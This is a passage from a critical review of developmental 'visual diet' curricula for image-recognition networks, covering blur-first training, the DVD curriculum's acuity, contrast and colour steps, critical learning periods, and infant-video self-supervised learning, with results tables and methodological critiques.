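Raj and colleagues describe the loss on clean images as marginal, which is fair for some of these networks but not for ResNet-50. Its errors on clean images rose by nearly half, while it gained 2.83 points on corrupted ones. The curriculum would reduce its total errors only if at least about 64% of the images in use were as badly corrupted as those in the benchmark. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 21%.

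Stronger blur worsens the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness to corruption. Raising the starting blur σ on ImageNet-100 from 4 to 8 to 16 increased ResNet-18's clean error from 14.18% to 15.24% to 17.48%. Lengthening the blurred phase on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 40% of training lowered corruption error from 19% to 17.3%, but raised clean error to 9.02%.

Ordinary augmentation does better on both measures. In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, also for 200 epochs. AugMix, which overlays several randomly altered copies of each picture, gave a corruption error of 11.2% and a clean error of 4.5%. Their own method, which also mixes pictures together and adds noise, gave 8.8% and 4.7%. With its standard schedule, the curriculum reached a corruption error of 17.58% at best on this network.

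Adding the curriculum to RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations to each picture, cut corruption error from 18.77% to 14.59% but raised clean error from 4.97% to 6.08%. Adding it to MixUp, which blends pairs of pictures, cut corruption error by only 0.34 points. These comparisons don't show that starting with blurred images helps, because only one network in each pair saw the curriculum's blurred images at all.

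### Constant blur does almost as well

The most informative experiment compares the curriculum with other ways of scheduling blur, all on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10.

| Schedule | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no blur | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| 20% of images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Equal stages of 20 epochs at σ = 2 and σ = 1 | 7.07% | 17.99% |
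| Share of blurred images shrinks gradually | 6.33% | 20.28% |
| 20 epochs of blur, then sharp only | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Reversed: sharp, then increasingly blurred | 14.95% | 35.98% |
| All images blurred throughout | 67.67% | 68.16% |

The curriculum lowered corruption error by 7.02 points compared with standard training. Blurring a constant 20% of images lowered it by 6.58 points and did less harm to accuracy on clean images. Raj and colleagues interpret the 0.44-point difference as a benefit of starting with only blurred images.

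That gap is too small to support the claim. The paper reports two corruption errors for the curriculum on this network and dataset, 18.78% and 17.58%, which differ by 1.20 points. Other studies also find variation of this size between runs that differ only in their random starting point. In Erichson and colleagues' study, the best and worst of five runs on the same benchmark differed by 0.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the method. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points with a different network.

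Even a reliable gap would not isolate the effect of order, because the curriculum also uses more blur. It blurs 36% of its images, at two strengths, while the constant schedule blurs 20%. A shuffled-order control would use the same mix throughout training, with 16% of images blurred at a σ of 2, 20% at a σ of 1 and the rest sharp.

The result for the gradually shrinking share of blurred images also suggests that late blur matters more than early blur. That schedule moves from blurred to sharp, as infant vision does, but its corruption error was more than two points higher than with a constant 20% share. A likely reason is that few blurred images remained near the end of training.

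A small, steady supply of altered images during training may be enough to keep a network robust to them. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of two alterations, motion blur and impulse noise, which turns random pixels very bright or dark. Error on noisy test images stayed low unless the mixture contained almost no noise. They also found that training on one alteration helps with others that look similar, so it can improve scores on a benchmark that excludes that exact alteration. The benchmark that Raj and colleagues used excludes Gaussian blur but includes defocus blur, which looks much like it.

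Good scores on the usual image corruptions may not carry over to others. When Mintun and colleagues built a new set of corruptions unlike the usual ones, AugMix's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, while an ordinary network's stayed at 27%. The curriculum needs the same test before anyone can call its robustness general.

The reversed schedule did very badly, but it is a poor control for order because it also contains much more blur. Its last 160 epochs use a σ of 2, while the curriculum's last 160 use mostly sharp images. The bad result mainly shows that a network needs plenty of sharp images.

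The schedule without replay is harder to interpret. Raj and colleagues attribute its clean error of 20.21% to forgetting, but this network had trained only on sharp images for 180 epochs, so forgetting should harm its recognition of blurred images, not sharp ones. The schedule also skips the intermediate blur level, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replay. The earlier object experiments are better evidence for replay, because tolerance of blur disappeared once blurred images were removed from the training set.

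### Why brightness and contrast changes cause more errors

The curriculum reduced errors on most corruptions, including several kinds of noise, but increased them on images with altered brightness or contrast. Raj and colleagues suggest that blurring removes the sparse details that remain visible in dark images. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers a more general explanation.

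Their analysis treats an image as a sum of striped patterns with different spatial frequencies. They subtracted clean images from their corrupted versions to measure which frequencies each corruption changed. Random noise contains far more high frequencies than natural images, which consist mostly of low ones. Blur also acts mainly on high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mainly on low ones. A network that relies on coarse, low-frequency information should therefore cope better with noise and blur but worse with fog and contrast changes.

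To test this, Yin and colleagues put a filter in front of a network so that only low frequencies reached it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on images with Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on images with one kind of noise. But it fell from 94.9% to 90.0% on images with altered brightness, from 90.0% to 81.9% with fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% with altered contrast. When they instead removed the lowest frequencies from ImageNet images, accuracy on images with fog rose from 57.2% to 64.6%.

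The curriculum's results mostly follow the same pattern, but more weakly. An exception is frost, another low-frequency corruption, on which the curriculum reduced errors. The curriculum's loss of accuracy on clean images also fits the account. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, a 2021 paper, notes that training a network to rely less on high frequencies considerably reduces its accuracy on clean images.

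*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points to the same weakness. It found that networks came to rely on low-frequency cues even in tasks that depend on texture. Light fog reduced their accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing the low frequencies from the images improved it by up to 40%.

Replay may be why the curriculum's networks favour low frequencies. *FastDINOv2* used a coarse-to-fine curriculum without replay to train a network on unlabelled pictures. The pictures were half their normal width and height for the first three-quarters of training, and full size after that. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on images with altered contrast and from 47.1% to 48.2% in fog, but fell from 32.1% to 29.6% on Gaussian noise and from 44.4% to 41.9% on Gaussian blur. This is the reverse of what Raj and colleagues found. The two studies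 differ in too many other ways to show whether replay explains the difference, but the result counts against the idea that a coarse start alone creates a lasting preference for coarse features.

Starting with coarse images can also save computation if the images are shrunk rather than blurred, as in FastDINOv2. On the full ImageNet, the complete FastDINOv2 method cut training time from 16.6 days to 10.3 and left average corruption error almost unchanged (56.7% against 56.5%), but clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. The method also covered patches of the full-size images with random noise in the last quarter of training, and in smaller experiments these patches accounted for nearly all the improvement in robustness.

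The frequency account doesn't explain every result. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although the account predicts an improvement. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in natural images.

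The trade-off is also not inevitable. AutoAugment, which applies a varied set of alterations chosen by an automated search, raised accuracy from 82% to 95% on contrast changes and from 73% to 88% on Gaussian blur. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast alterations beforehand, so the gains did not come simply from training on the test corruptions. Varied alterations seem to keep a network from depending on one band of frequencies, and a curriculum that varies only blur lacks that variety.

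### Whether early blur does permanent harm

Raj and colleagues present their results as a challenge to *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), which found that early blur can permanently harm a network. Researchers usually attribute critical periods in animals to chemical changes that make the brain less plastic, but networks have no such chemistry.

Achille and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a blurred phase of varying length, every network trained on clear images for another 160 epochs, the same number as the comparison network. If the blurred phase lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than normal, up to three times as high. In another experiment, 40 epochs of blur did the most harm when they started around epoch 30 and almost none when they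 started late in training.

Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down pictures or with swapped category labels. Even training on pure noise did less harm than training on blurred pictures. The researchers' explanation is that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that images have no fine structure.

They also measured how strongly the network's answers depended on the weights in each layer. With clear images, the middle layers mattered most, but blur shifted the dependence to the highest layers. The network could partly reorganize itself if the blur ended early, but its middle layers remained underdeveloped if the blur ended late.

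Other experiments suggest that critical periods are common in deep networks but not universal. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traced them to the depth of the network and the structure of the data. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network that received two inputs, one of them blurred at first, never learned to make full use of the blurred one, much as a child with a lazy eye may not use that eye even after treatment. But *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found no critical period for learning a second language under ordinary training. One appeared only when the researchers artificially reduced the models' plasticity partway through.

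The work by Achille and colleagues conflicts less with the Visual Acuity Curriculum than it appears to. They measured accuracy only on clean images, where the curriculum lowered it in every comparison. Raj and colleagues accept that the critical-period account holds for clean accuracy, but disagree with Achille and colleagues about whether the loss is worth accepting for the sake of robustness.

The difference in the size of the harm is also understandable. The curriculum's blurred phase ends at epoch 40, about where severe damage began in the earlier study, and only its first 13 epochs consist entirely of images with the heaviest blur. Much of the remaining loss may not come from early blur, since blurring a constant 20% of images raised clean error by 0.75 points, compared with 1.20 for the curriculum. The curriculum network also trained on about a third fewer sharp images than the standard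 one, a difference that Achille and colleagues avoided.

"Permanent" is probably too strong a word for the damage. In the main experiment of Achille and colleagues, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so it was at about 5% of its initial value when clear images replaced the blurred ones after 100 epochs. They also found a critical period with a constant rate, but that rate was very low. Pawlak found that restoring the high initial rate removes most of the damage, and that recovery improves as the restored rate increases. With moderate Gaussian blur, the loss was under 2 percentage points even without restoring the rate.

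Pawlak also found that networks that began training on only 1,000 clear images, 2% of the training set, ended up less accurate than those that began on heavily corrupted images. The lasting damage may therefore come from fitting any unrepresentative set of images too closely before seeing the rest.

The two findings are compatible for clean images, because a short period of blur lowers accuracy a little and a long one lowers it much more. They don't directly conflict for corrupted images, which Achille and colleagues did not test. Replay would guard against the forgetting that a restored learning rate can cause, though a network that keeps seeing blurred images may not need the blurred start.

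## Training on simulated acuity, contrast and colour from birth to age 25

Babies have blurry vision, miss faint patterns and see little colour. The Visual Acuity Curriculum imitates only the blur, but Lu and colleagues built a curriculum that simulates all three limits at once. Their developmental visual diet (DVD) follows measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. It adjusts the training images in every epoch, whereas most earlier curricula moved through a few fixed levels of blur.

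DVD raised shape bias much more than blur-first training had. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the increase to contrast sensitivity rather than acuity. They also ran the shuffled-order control missing from the Visual Acuity Curriculum work. How much we can conclude from either finding depends on the details of the simulation.

### How the three transformations work

DVD changes only the training images, so it works with any network. In each epoch, the program assigns the network an age and degrades every training image to match what people of that age can see. The test images are always clear.

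The first step is blur. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the formula that converts an acuity x into a blur σ becomes:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × 224 / (100 × x) ≈ 0.3 / x

This gives a σ of about 9 for a newborn with 20/600 vision, 1.5 for a six-month-old with 20/100 vision, and 0.3, a barely noticeable blur, for an adult with 20/20 vision.

The second step imitates poor contrast sensitivity. The program breaks the picture down into striped patterns of different spatial frequencies and calculates the power, or strength, of each. It deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold, then rebuilds the picture from the rest. At an age of t months:

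threshold = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets the threshold at birth. The brackets around t/λ mean rounding down. A smaller λ makes the threshold fall faster with age.

Suppose the strongest pattern has a power of 1,000,000 and β is 0.0001. At birth, C is close to 0, so the threshold is about 100. The program keeps a pattern with a power of 5,000 but deletes one with a power of 40. If C later reaches 0.7 and the divisor is still 1, the threshold falls to 30 and the program keeps the weaker pattern too. In an adult, C is 1, so the threshold is zero and the program deletes nothing.

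The third step mixes the colour picture with a grey copy, where S is colour sensitivity from 0 to 1:

image = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × colour picture

For example, a red pixel with values of 200, 50 and 50 has a brightness of about 95. With S at 0.25, its values become 121, 84 and 84, a greyish red.

Lu and colleagues do not claim that these pictures show exactly what a baby sees. Their main version uses a single contrast sensitivity for each age, although real sensitivity also depends on spatial frequency. They also tried a version with a softer threshold, one with a separate sensitivity for each frequency, and one that weakens faint patterns without deleting them. All three gave similar shape bias, with one training run each.

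### How training time maps onto age

The setting α determines how many months of simulated age pass in each epoch. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of α, β and λ on mini-ecoset, a set of 280,000 pictures, and chose three. DVD-P favours recognition performance, DVD-S favours shape bias, and DVD-B balances the two. In a 300-epoch run, the three reach adult vision at very different points.

| Version | Months per epoch (α) | β | λ | Epoch at which age reaches 25 | Epochs left with adult vision |
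|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 75 | 225 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

In DVD-B, λ has no effect before age 25 because t/150 rounds down to 0 or 1 until then. The contrast threshold therefore falls only as C rises.

Blur fades much faster than the contrast limit. By Maurer's figures, acuity reaches about 20/100 at six months, which is epoch 3 of DVD-B. If C is proportional to the peak sensitivities that Dekker and colleagues measured, the contrast threshold is still half its initial value at age 4 (epoch 24) and about 5% of it at age 12 (epoch 72). Heavy blur therefore lasts for about 1% of the run, while the contrast limit affects the pictures for dozens of epochs.

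### Shape bias and accuracy

The main results come from ResNet-50 networks trained on the full ecoset. An ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. DVD-P improved both, to 0.70 and 65.03%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. DVD-S reached 0.90, which is within the range people show across individual categories, but it lost the most accuracy.

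Both the ordinary network and the DVD networks used standard augmentation, which included random blur and greyscale, so the ordinary network was a stronger comparison than one trained only on sharp colour pictures. Some exposure to blurred and grey pictures is therefore not enough to produce DVD's shape bias, although DVD's degradations were more severe and more frequent.

The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers average the scores. The 0.34 is the median across 16 categories of test image, but the same paper gives the ordinary network's average during training as about 0.43. *Getting into Shape*, an earlier conference version by Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), reported a rise from 45% to 81% for DVD-B. That relative increase of 80% is smaller than the later paper's 141%, but still large.

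Lu and colleagues applied DVD-B to eight more network designs, including AlexNet and two vision transformers, and shape bias rose substantially in all of them. It also rose when networks trained on ImageNet, and when they learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. The researchers did not adjust the curriculum's settings for any of these tests. But they had chosen those settings partly for the shape bias they produced, and they tested every network on the same kind of cue-conflict images, so the results are not fully independent evidence.

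Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that ordinary convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their architecture, so more data or augmentation will not fix the problem. The DVD results are hard to reconcile with this claim, because DVD is a form of augmentation and it gave an ordinary ResNet-50 a strong shape bias. Kayyam could still be right that such networks do not combine the parts of an object as people do, since a network can score well on cue-conflict images by ignoring texture.

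Lu and colleagues looked for evidence of this by mapping which regions of a picture most influenced each answer. DVD-B relied on patches spread over the object's shape, while the ordinary network relied more on small patches or the background. This is encouraging, but the maps are coarse and come from a single trained network.

Shape bias appeared by epoch 10 of DVD-B, a simulated age of about 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with evidence that children have a shape bias at around age two. But that evidence concerns how toddlers extend new words to other objects, not how they handle misleading textures.

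It matters more whether the shape bias survives training on clear pictures, since networks trained on blurred objects soon lost their tolerance of blur. DVD-P is the best evidence that it does, because its shape bias was 0.70 after 225 epochs of adult vision. The evidence from DVD-B is less clear, because Lu and colleagues state that all networks trained for 300 epochs, but their curves for DVD-B stop at age 25, which is epoch 150, and the conference version describes a 150-epoch run. If training ended there, the network had almost no time on clear pictures in which to lose the bias.

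The low learning rate may also have preserved what the networks learned early. It was 0.0001, the lowest constant rate in Vogelsang and colleagues' study of plasticity. Less of the bias might survive at a higher rate.

### Whether DVD holds the record for shape bias

Lu and colleagues describe DVD's reliance on shape as the strongest reported so far, and their May 2026 conference poster repeats the claim. The claim is wrong if it refers to shape bias on the usual cue-conflict images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) had already reported a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with an average of 96% for people.

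Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti generate pictures from written descriptions. Researchers can use such a model as a classifier by checking which description, such as "a cat" or "a car", best accounts for a given picture. Imagen beats DVD-S's scores on both ecoset (0.90) and mini-ecoset (0.94). Stable Diffusion and Parti also beat the ecoset score, but gaps of two or three points mean little because the studies may average across categories differently.

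The conference version made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that DVD networks outperform all conventional vision models trained on natural images. A ResNet-50 is far smaller than an image generator, and DVD-S reached its score after training on only 1.5 million labelled photographs. But Wolff and colleagues later got 0.96 from an existing model by blurring the test pictures, so a high score does not require special training.

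### Shapes hidden in scenes

IllusionBench is a harder test of shape recognition. Its 6,874 pictures show 11 kinds of scene, and the parts of each scene together form one of 16 hidden shapes. For example, the trees in a forest might form the outline of a cat. Each model assigned every picture to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Lu and colleagues counted how often that category matched the shape and how often it matched the scene.

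| Model | Hidden shapes named correctly |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.47% |
| ResNet-50, trained on restyled pictures | 14.32% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 15.45% |
| DVD-P | 16.43% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 16.72% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |
| DVD-S | 36.21% |

DVD-S, trained on ImageNet for this test, identified about four times as many hidden shapes as the ordinary ResNet-50, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes, which people find easy to see. It named the scene in only 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for the other models.

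No single DVD network produced all the best results in the paper. DVD-P was the version that improved accuracy on ecoset, but it found only about as many hidden shapes as CLIP and ViT-L. The main results on damaged images came from DVD-B, and the best results on shape came from DVD-S.

The test shows why shape bias is an incomplete measure. One network was trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer revealed the category. It had a high shape bias but found only 14% of the hidden shapes. Lu and colleagues found that this network's internal representations grouped the test pictures mainly by scene, while those of the DVD networks grouped them by hidden shape.

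The comparison with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout is weak. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked these models to find the hidden shape, but the instruction in their methods section is only to name the best ImageNet category, with no mention of hidden shapes. A model that saw both the forest and the cat could reasonably have named the forest. The scores measure what the models named first, and the models might have done much better if asked directly about the hidden shape. Their developers have also since replaced all three models, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform.

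More recent evidence suggests that a gap remains, though on a different test. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, describes a study led by Biyu He of New York University. Her team separately altered the global shape, internal parts and texture of object pictures, then showed the pictures to people and more than 200 networks. When only global shape remained, the networks did worse than people. One remedy the study suggests is to teach networks shape before adding texture, which is close to what DVD attempts.

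*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that many tests of shape and texture focus on an object's outer contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also reveal its shape. Cue-conflict and hidden-shape pictures depend heavily on overall layout, so good scores on them don't show how well DVD networks use shading. The contrast step could make it harder for the networks to learn to use shading, because soft shading is often faint and the program deletes faint patterns.

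Networks can also learn about shape without degraded pictures. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on what a moving agent sees. The networks changed from relying on colour to relying on shape, and in further experiments the researchers traced the change to seeing each object from many angles. Children see objects from many angles while their vision is still limited, so even if DVD works well in networks, early visual limits may not be the main source of human shape perception.

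### Results on damaged images

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on the 16 corruptions described earlier, using three training runs. At high severities, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images degraded by, for example, pixelation or compression. As objects and faces became more blurred, its accuracy fell roughly in line with that of the 20 people Jang and Tong had tested.

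The gains on noise are the most informative, because neither network trained on noisy pictures. DVD's contrast step may explain them. It removes weak patterns early in training, so the network may learn to depend on strong ones. Random noise disturbs strong patterns less because it has only a little power at each of many spatial frequencies.

In a single run, DVD-P also did better than the ordinary network across the corruptions. It was more accurate on clear pictures too, so it seems to have avoided the trade-off that affected every network trained with the Visual Acuity Curriculum. This is one of DVD's most promising results for engineers, but more runs are needed to confirm it.

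Lu and colleagues describe DVD as more robust to all 16 corruptions they tested, but these leave out fog and changes in brightness and contrast, which are the most likely to cause trouble. Networks that rely on coarse patterns, including those trained with the Visual Acuity Curriculum, tend to do worse when brightness or contrast changes, and DVD might too.

The DVD study also did not compare its method with strong augmentation methods such as AugMix, which beat the Visual Acuity Curriculum on both clean and corrupted images. DVD doubled an ordinary network's accuracy on severely corrupted images, which is a large gain, but existing methods might achieve as much without simulating visual development.

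### Why contrast mattered more than blur

Lu and colleagues trained networks on all seven combinations of DVD's three limits to find out which ones raised shape bias. Acuity alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, only slightly above the ordinary network's 0.34. Acuity and colour together gave 0.44. Contrast alone gave 0.73, and all three limits gave 0.85. They ran each combination only once, but the gap between acuity and contrast is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

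The same pattern appeared in tests of robustness. Contrast alone helped with most corruptions and contributed most to resistance to adversarial attacks. Acuity and colour helped mainly with certain kinds of blur and with compressed images. Combining all three worked best. Lu and colleagues overstate the role of contrast when they write, in their methods section, that it alone matched the full curriculum's shape bias.

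This result challenges the earlier experiments' focus on blur. Lu and colleagues argue that coarse patterns are useful for learning shape only if they are strong, because strong ones show an object's layout while faint ones look more like texture. Blur keeps both, but the contrast threshold keeps only the strong ones. On this account, blur-first training failed to produce a large shape bias partly because it removed the wrong information.

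But the comparison between contrast and acuity is unequal, because heavy blur lasts for only about three epochs of DVD-B and the contrast limit lasts far longer. Lu and colleagues suggest that contrast may have more influence because it matures more slowly. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this slower maturation from the effect of the kind of information each step removes.

The contrast step also removes fine detail, because fine patterns in natural photographs are usually much weaker than coarse ones, and a threshold on strength deletes the weakest patterns first. Power is the square of amplitude, so a β of 0.0001 deletes patterns with less than 1% of the strongest amplitude. Suppose that a pattern repeating once across the picture has a tenth of the strongest amplitude, and that amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency. At birth, this threshold would then remove everything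 finer than about 10 cycles across the picture, even though a newborn can resolve 15 cycles.

On the same assumptions, the contrast step in DVD-B still removes patterns finer than about 14 cycles at age 4 and 45 cycles at age 12, long after the separate blur has almost gone. These limits vary between pictures, and strong edges survive better than they would under ordinary blur. Even so, some of the effect that Lu and colleagues attribute to contrast may come from a longer period without fine detail.

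Earlier results also suggest that blur can raise shape bias considerably if there is enough of it. Jang and Tong's networks and Vogelsang and colleagues' blurred-grey-first network were trained with much more blur than DVD's acuity-only network, and all had a higher shape bias. However, the networks and pictures also differed from DVD's. A fairer test would train an acuity-only network with blur that fades as slowly as DVD's contrast limit.

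If the slow fading matters, DVD depends on the later gains in contrast sensitivity, which are among the least certain parts of the developmental evidence. Lu and colleagues accept that the measurements may reflect non-visual factors and call their version an approximation. An eight-year-old may therefore see faint patterns much better than the simulation assumes.

Simulating development to age 25 also fits poorly with the age at which people become robust. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, compared 146 children with 9 adults in over 23,000 trials and found that the ability to recognize objects in altered images was essentially in place by age five. DVD-B reaches that age at epoch 30, with most of its simulated development still to come. Later changes in contrast sensitivity may help a network, but they can't explain why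 five-year-olds are already robust.

### Whether the order matters

The strongest evidence that developmental order matters comes from the shuffled-order control, a version of DVD-B with its levels of degradation in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the network trained in developmental order had a higher shape bias than the control. In the middle and later parts of training, it also named more shapes and fewer textures. These results are averages of three runs.

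The network trained on the developmental schedule had a stronger shape bias than the one trained on a shuffled schedule, which suggests that early experience had a lasting effect. If the networks had simply forgotten their early training, the shuffled one should have had the stronger shape bias. The developmental schedule ends with the clearest pictures, which should encourage a network to use texture, while a shuffled schedule can include heavily degraded pictures near the end.

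The size of that effect is uncertain. Lu and colleagues call the difference marked, but they present it as curves and do not state how much of the rise from 0.34 to 0.83 remains after shuffling. The fair comparison is at the end of the full schedule, because only then have both networks had equal exposure to the simulated ages. At epoch 10, the developmental network has seen only pictures from simulated infancy, while the shuffled one has seen pictures from many ages.

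The control also covers only shape bias and the choices behind it. Lu and colleagues did not report how the shuffled network did on hidden shapes, corruptions or adversarial attacks, so all of DVD's gains on those tests could come from exposure to degraded pictures. This is a serious possibility for corruptions, because blurring a constant 20% of pictures worked almost as well as the Visual Acuity Curriculum. A high shape bias does not rule it out, because a network can have a high shape bias without being robust.

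Shuffling also differs from mixed training, in which every picture would get its own random age and each batch would contain the full range of ages. DVD assigns one age to each epoch, so a shuffled network presumably spends a whole epoch on newborn vision and might then jump straight to adult vision. Those jumps could disrupt learning in a way that mixed training would not. Lu and colleagues present their result as an advantage over random augmentation, but their method would need to outperform mixed training to support that claim.

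They also suggest why humans might develop in this order even if mixing worked equally well. People have to use their eyes while they are still learning to see, and degraded vision at random moments throughout life would be dangerous. Babies can manage with poor sight for a while because their parents look after them. Networks don't have this constraint, because they can finish training before anyone relies on them.

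## Learning without labels from videos like those an infant sees

Most of the networks described so far learned from labelled photographs, whereas babies get very few labels and see continuous scenes. Two research groups have tested developmental order with unlabelled video, which is closer to what infants experience. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026), Cai, Lin and colleagues blurred the video and removed its colour early in training. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues sorted unblurred video by the age of the infants whose head cameras recorded it.

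### How a network learns from video without labels

Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a task that a program can create from the pictures alone. In a common method called SimCLR, the program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart. For a copy a whose partner is b, the loss is:

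loss = −log [exp(sim(a, b) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(a, k) ÷ τ)]

Here sim measures how similar two embeddings are. The sum covers b and all the other pictures in the batch, the group of pictures the network processes in one training step. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly training focuses on the pictures that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose a has a similarity of 0.9 to b and 0.5 to the only other picture. When τ is 0.5, the fraction in the formula is 0.69, so this comparison still changes the network considerably. When τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.98, so the comparison changes the network little and harder cases have more influence.

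Another method, DINO, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network, without comparing different pictures. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

Neighbouring video frames usually show the same object from slightly different angles, so a program can treat them as a matching pair, just as it does two copies of one picture. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, used this continuity between frames to train networks on head-camera video from three young children, and the networks learned features useful for recognizing categories of object. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) applied the same principle to toddlers' video, using a setting in seconds for how slowly the embeddings should change.

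Researchers test such a network by feature transfer, as in the experiments with faces, and only the simple classifier they add at the end uses labels.

### The CATDiet and CombDiet schedules

Cai and colleagues call their curriculum CATDiet, for colour, acuity and temporal continuity. It lasts 30 epochs and combines five stages of colour with five stages of blur. The colour and blur stages change at different times, which gives eight steps.

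| Epochs | Blur (σ, in pixels) | Share of full colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 | 20–36% |
| 11–16 | 3 | 36–52% |
| 17 | 2 | 36–52% |
| 18–22 | 2 | 52–68% |
| 23 | 1 | 52–68% |
| 24–25 | 1 | 68–84% |
| 26–28 | 0 | 68–84% |
| 29–30 | 0 | 84–100% |

The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so by Lu and colleagues' formula the heaviest blur corresponds to about 20/270 vision, which is much sharper than a newborn's. CATDiet also leaves out reduced contrast, the limit that mattered most in Lu and colleagues' curriculum. Throughout the 30 epochs, training makes the embeddings of neighbouring frames more similar.

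CombDiet starts with CATDiet, then adds 70 epochs of standard training, keeping the frame-to-frame objective to the end. The standard image alterations in SimCLR and DINO already include random blur and greyscale, so the second phase resembles mixed training and gives the network less opportunity to forget how to handle degraded pictures.

### Order controls on videos of single objects

The first tests used CO3D, a collection of videos in which the camera circles one object. Cai and colleagues chose about 4,500 objects in ten categories and took ten frames from each video. They report corruption error relative to AlexNet's, so a score above 100% is worse than AlexNet. These are the results for a ResNet trained with SimCLR on the colour schedule alone.

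| Colour schedule | Corruption error |
|---|---|
| Developmental order | 84.4% |
| Shuffled | 87.3% |
| Full colour throughout | 90.8% |
| Reversed | 95.2% |

The shuffled control is better than the one in Lu and colleagues' study because each batch is a random sample from all five colour stages, so training is truly mixed, with no abrupt jumps between epochs. Developmental order reduced corruption error by 6.4 points compared with full colour throughout. Shuffled training reduced it by 3.5 points, so a little over half of the benefit came from seeing faded pictures in any order. The remaining 2.9 points are evidence that order matters, but they may not measure its effect exactly. The developmental schedule spends a third of its epochs on the greyest pictures, and the shuffled network saw fewer of these if its pool contained the five stages in equal parts.

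The ranking was similar for blur, with the developmental order ahead of the shuffled and reversed ones. But the network trained on the blur schedule alone recognized only 55.8% of clean pictures, compared with 68.5% for the colour schedule.

Combining colour, blur and the frame-to-frame objective lowered corruption error to 72.3%, compared with between 84% and 87% for each alone. The temperature, τ, may explain part of this drop. In the SimCLR experiments, Cai and colleagues lowered τ from 0.5 to 0.1 as the colour and blur stages advanced, but kept it at 0.1 for the network that used only the frame-to-frame objective. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the combined version was also the best with DINO, where temperatures stayed fixed.

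Cai and colleagues also measured how sensitive the network was to small changes in its weights. Sensitivity rose, peaked around epoch 5 and then declined, which they compare to the rise and fall in the density of connections in a macaque's visual cortex. In the shuffled network, sensitivity only declined. However, the peak came in the middle of the first stage, before the blur or the range of colour had changed, so the gradual improvement in picture quality could not have caused it, though starting with degraded pictures may have.

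The other parallel is with the "visual cliff", a classic experiment in which babies hesitate to crawl over a glass surface with a drop beneath it. The CATDiet network judged depth correctly in three computer-generated versions of the scene, while the shuffled one did not, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Training on one child's head-camera footage

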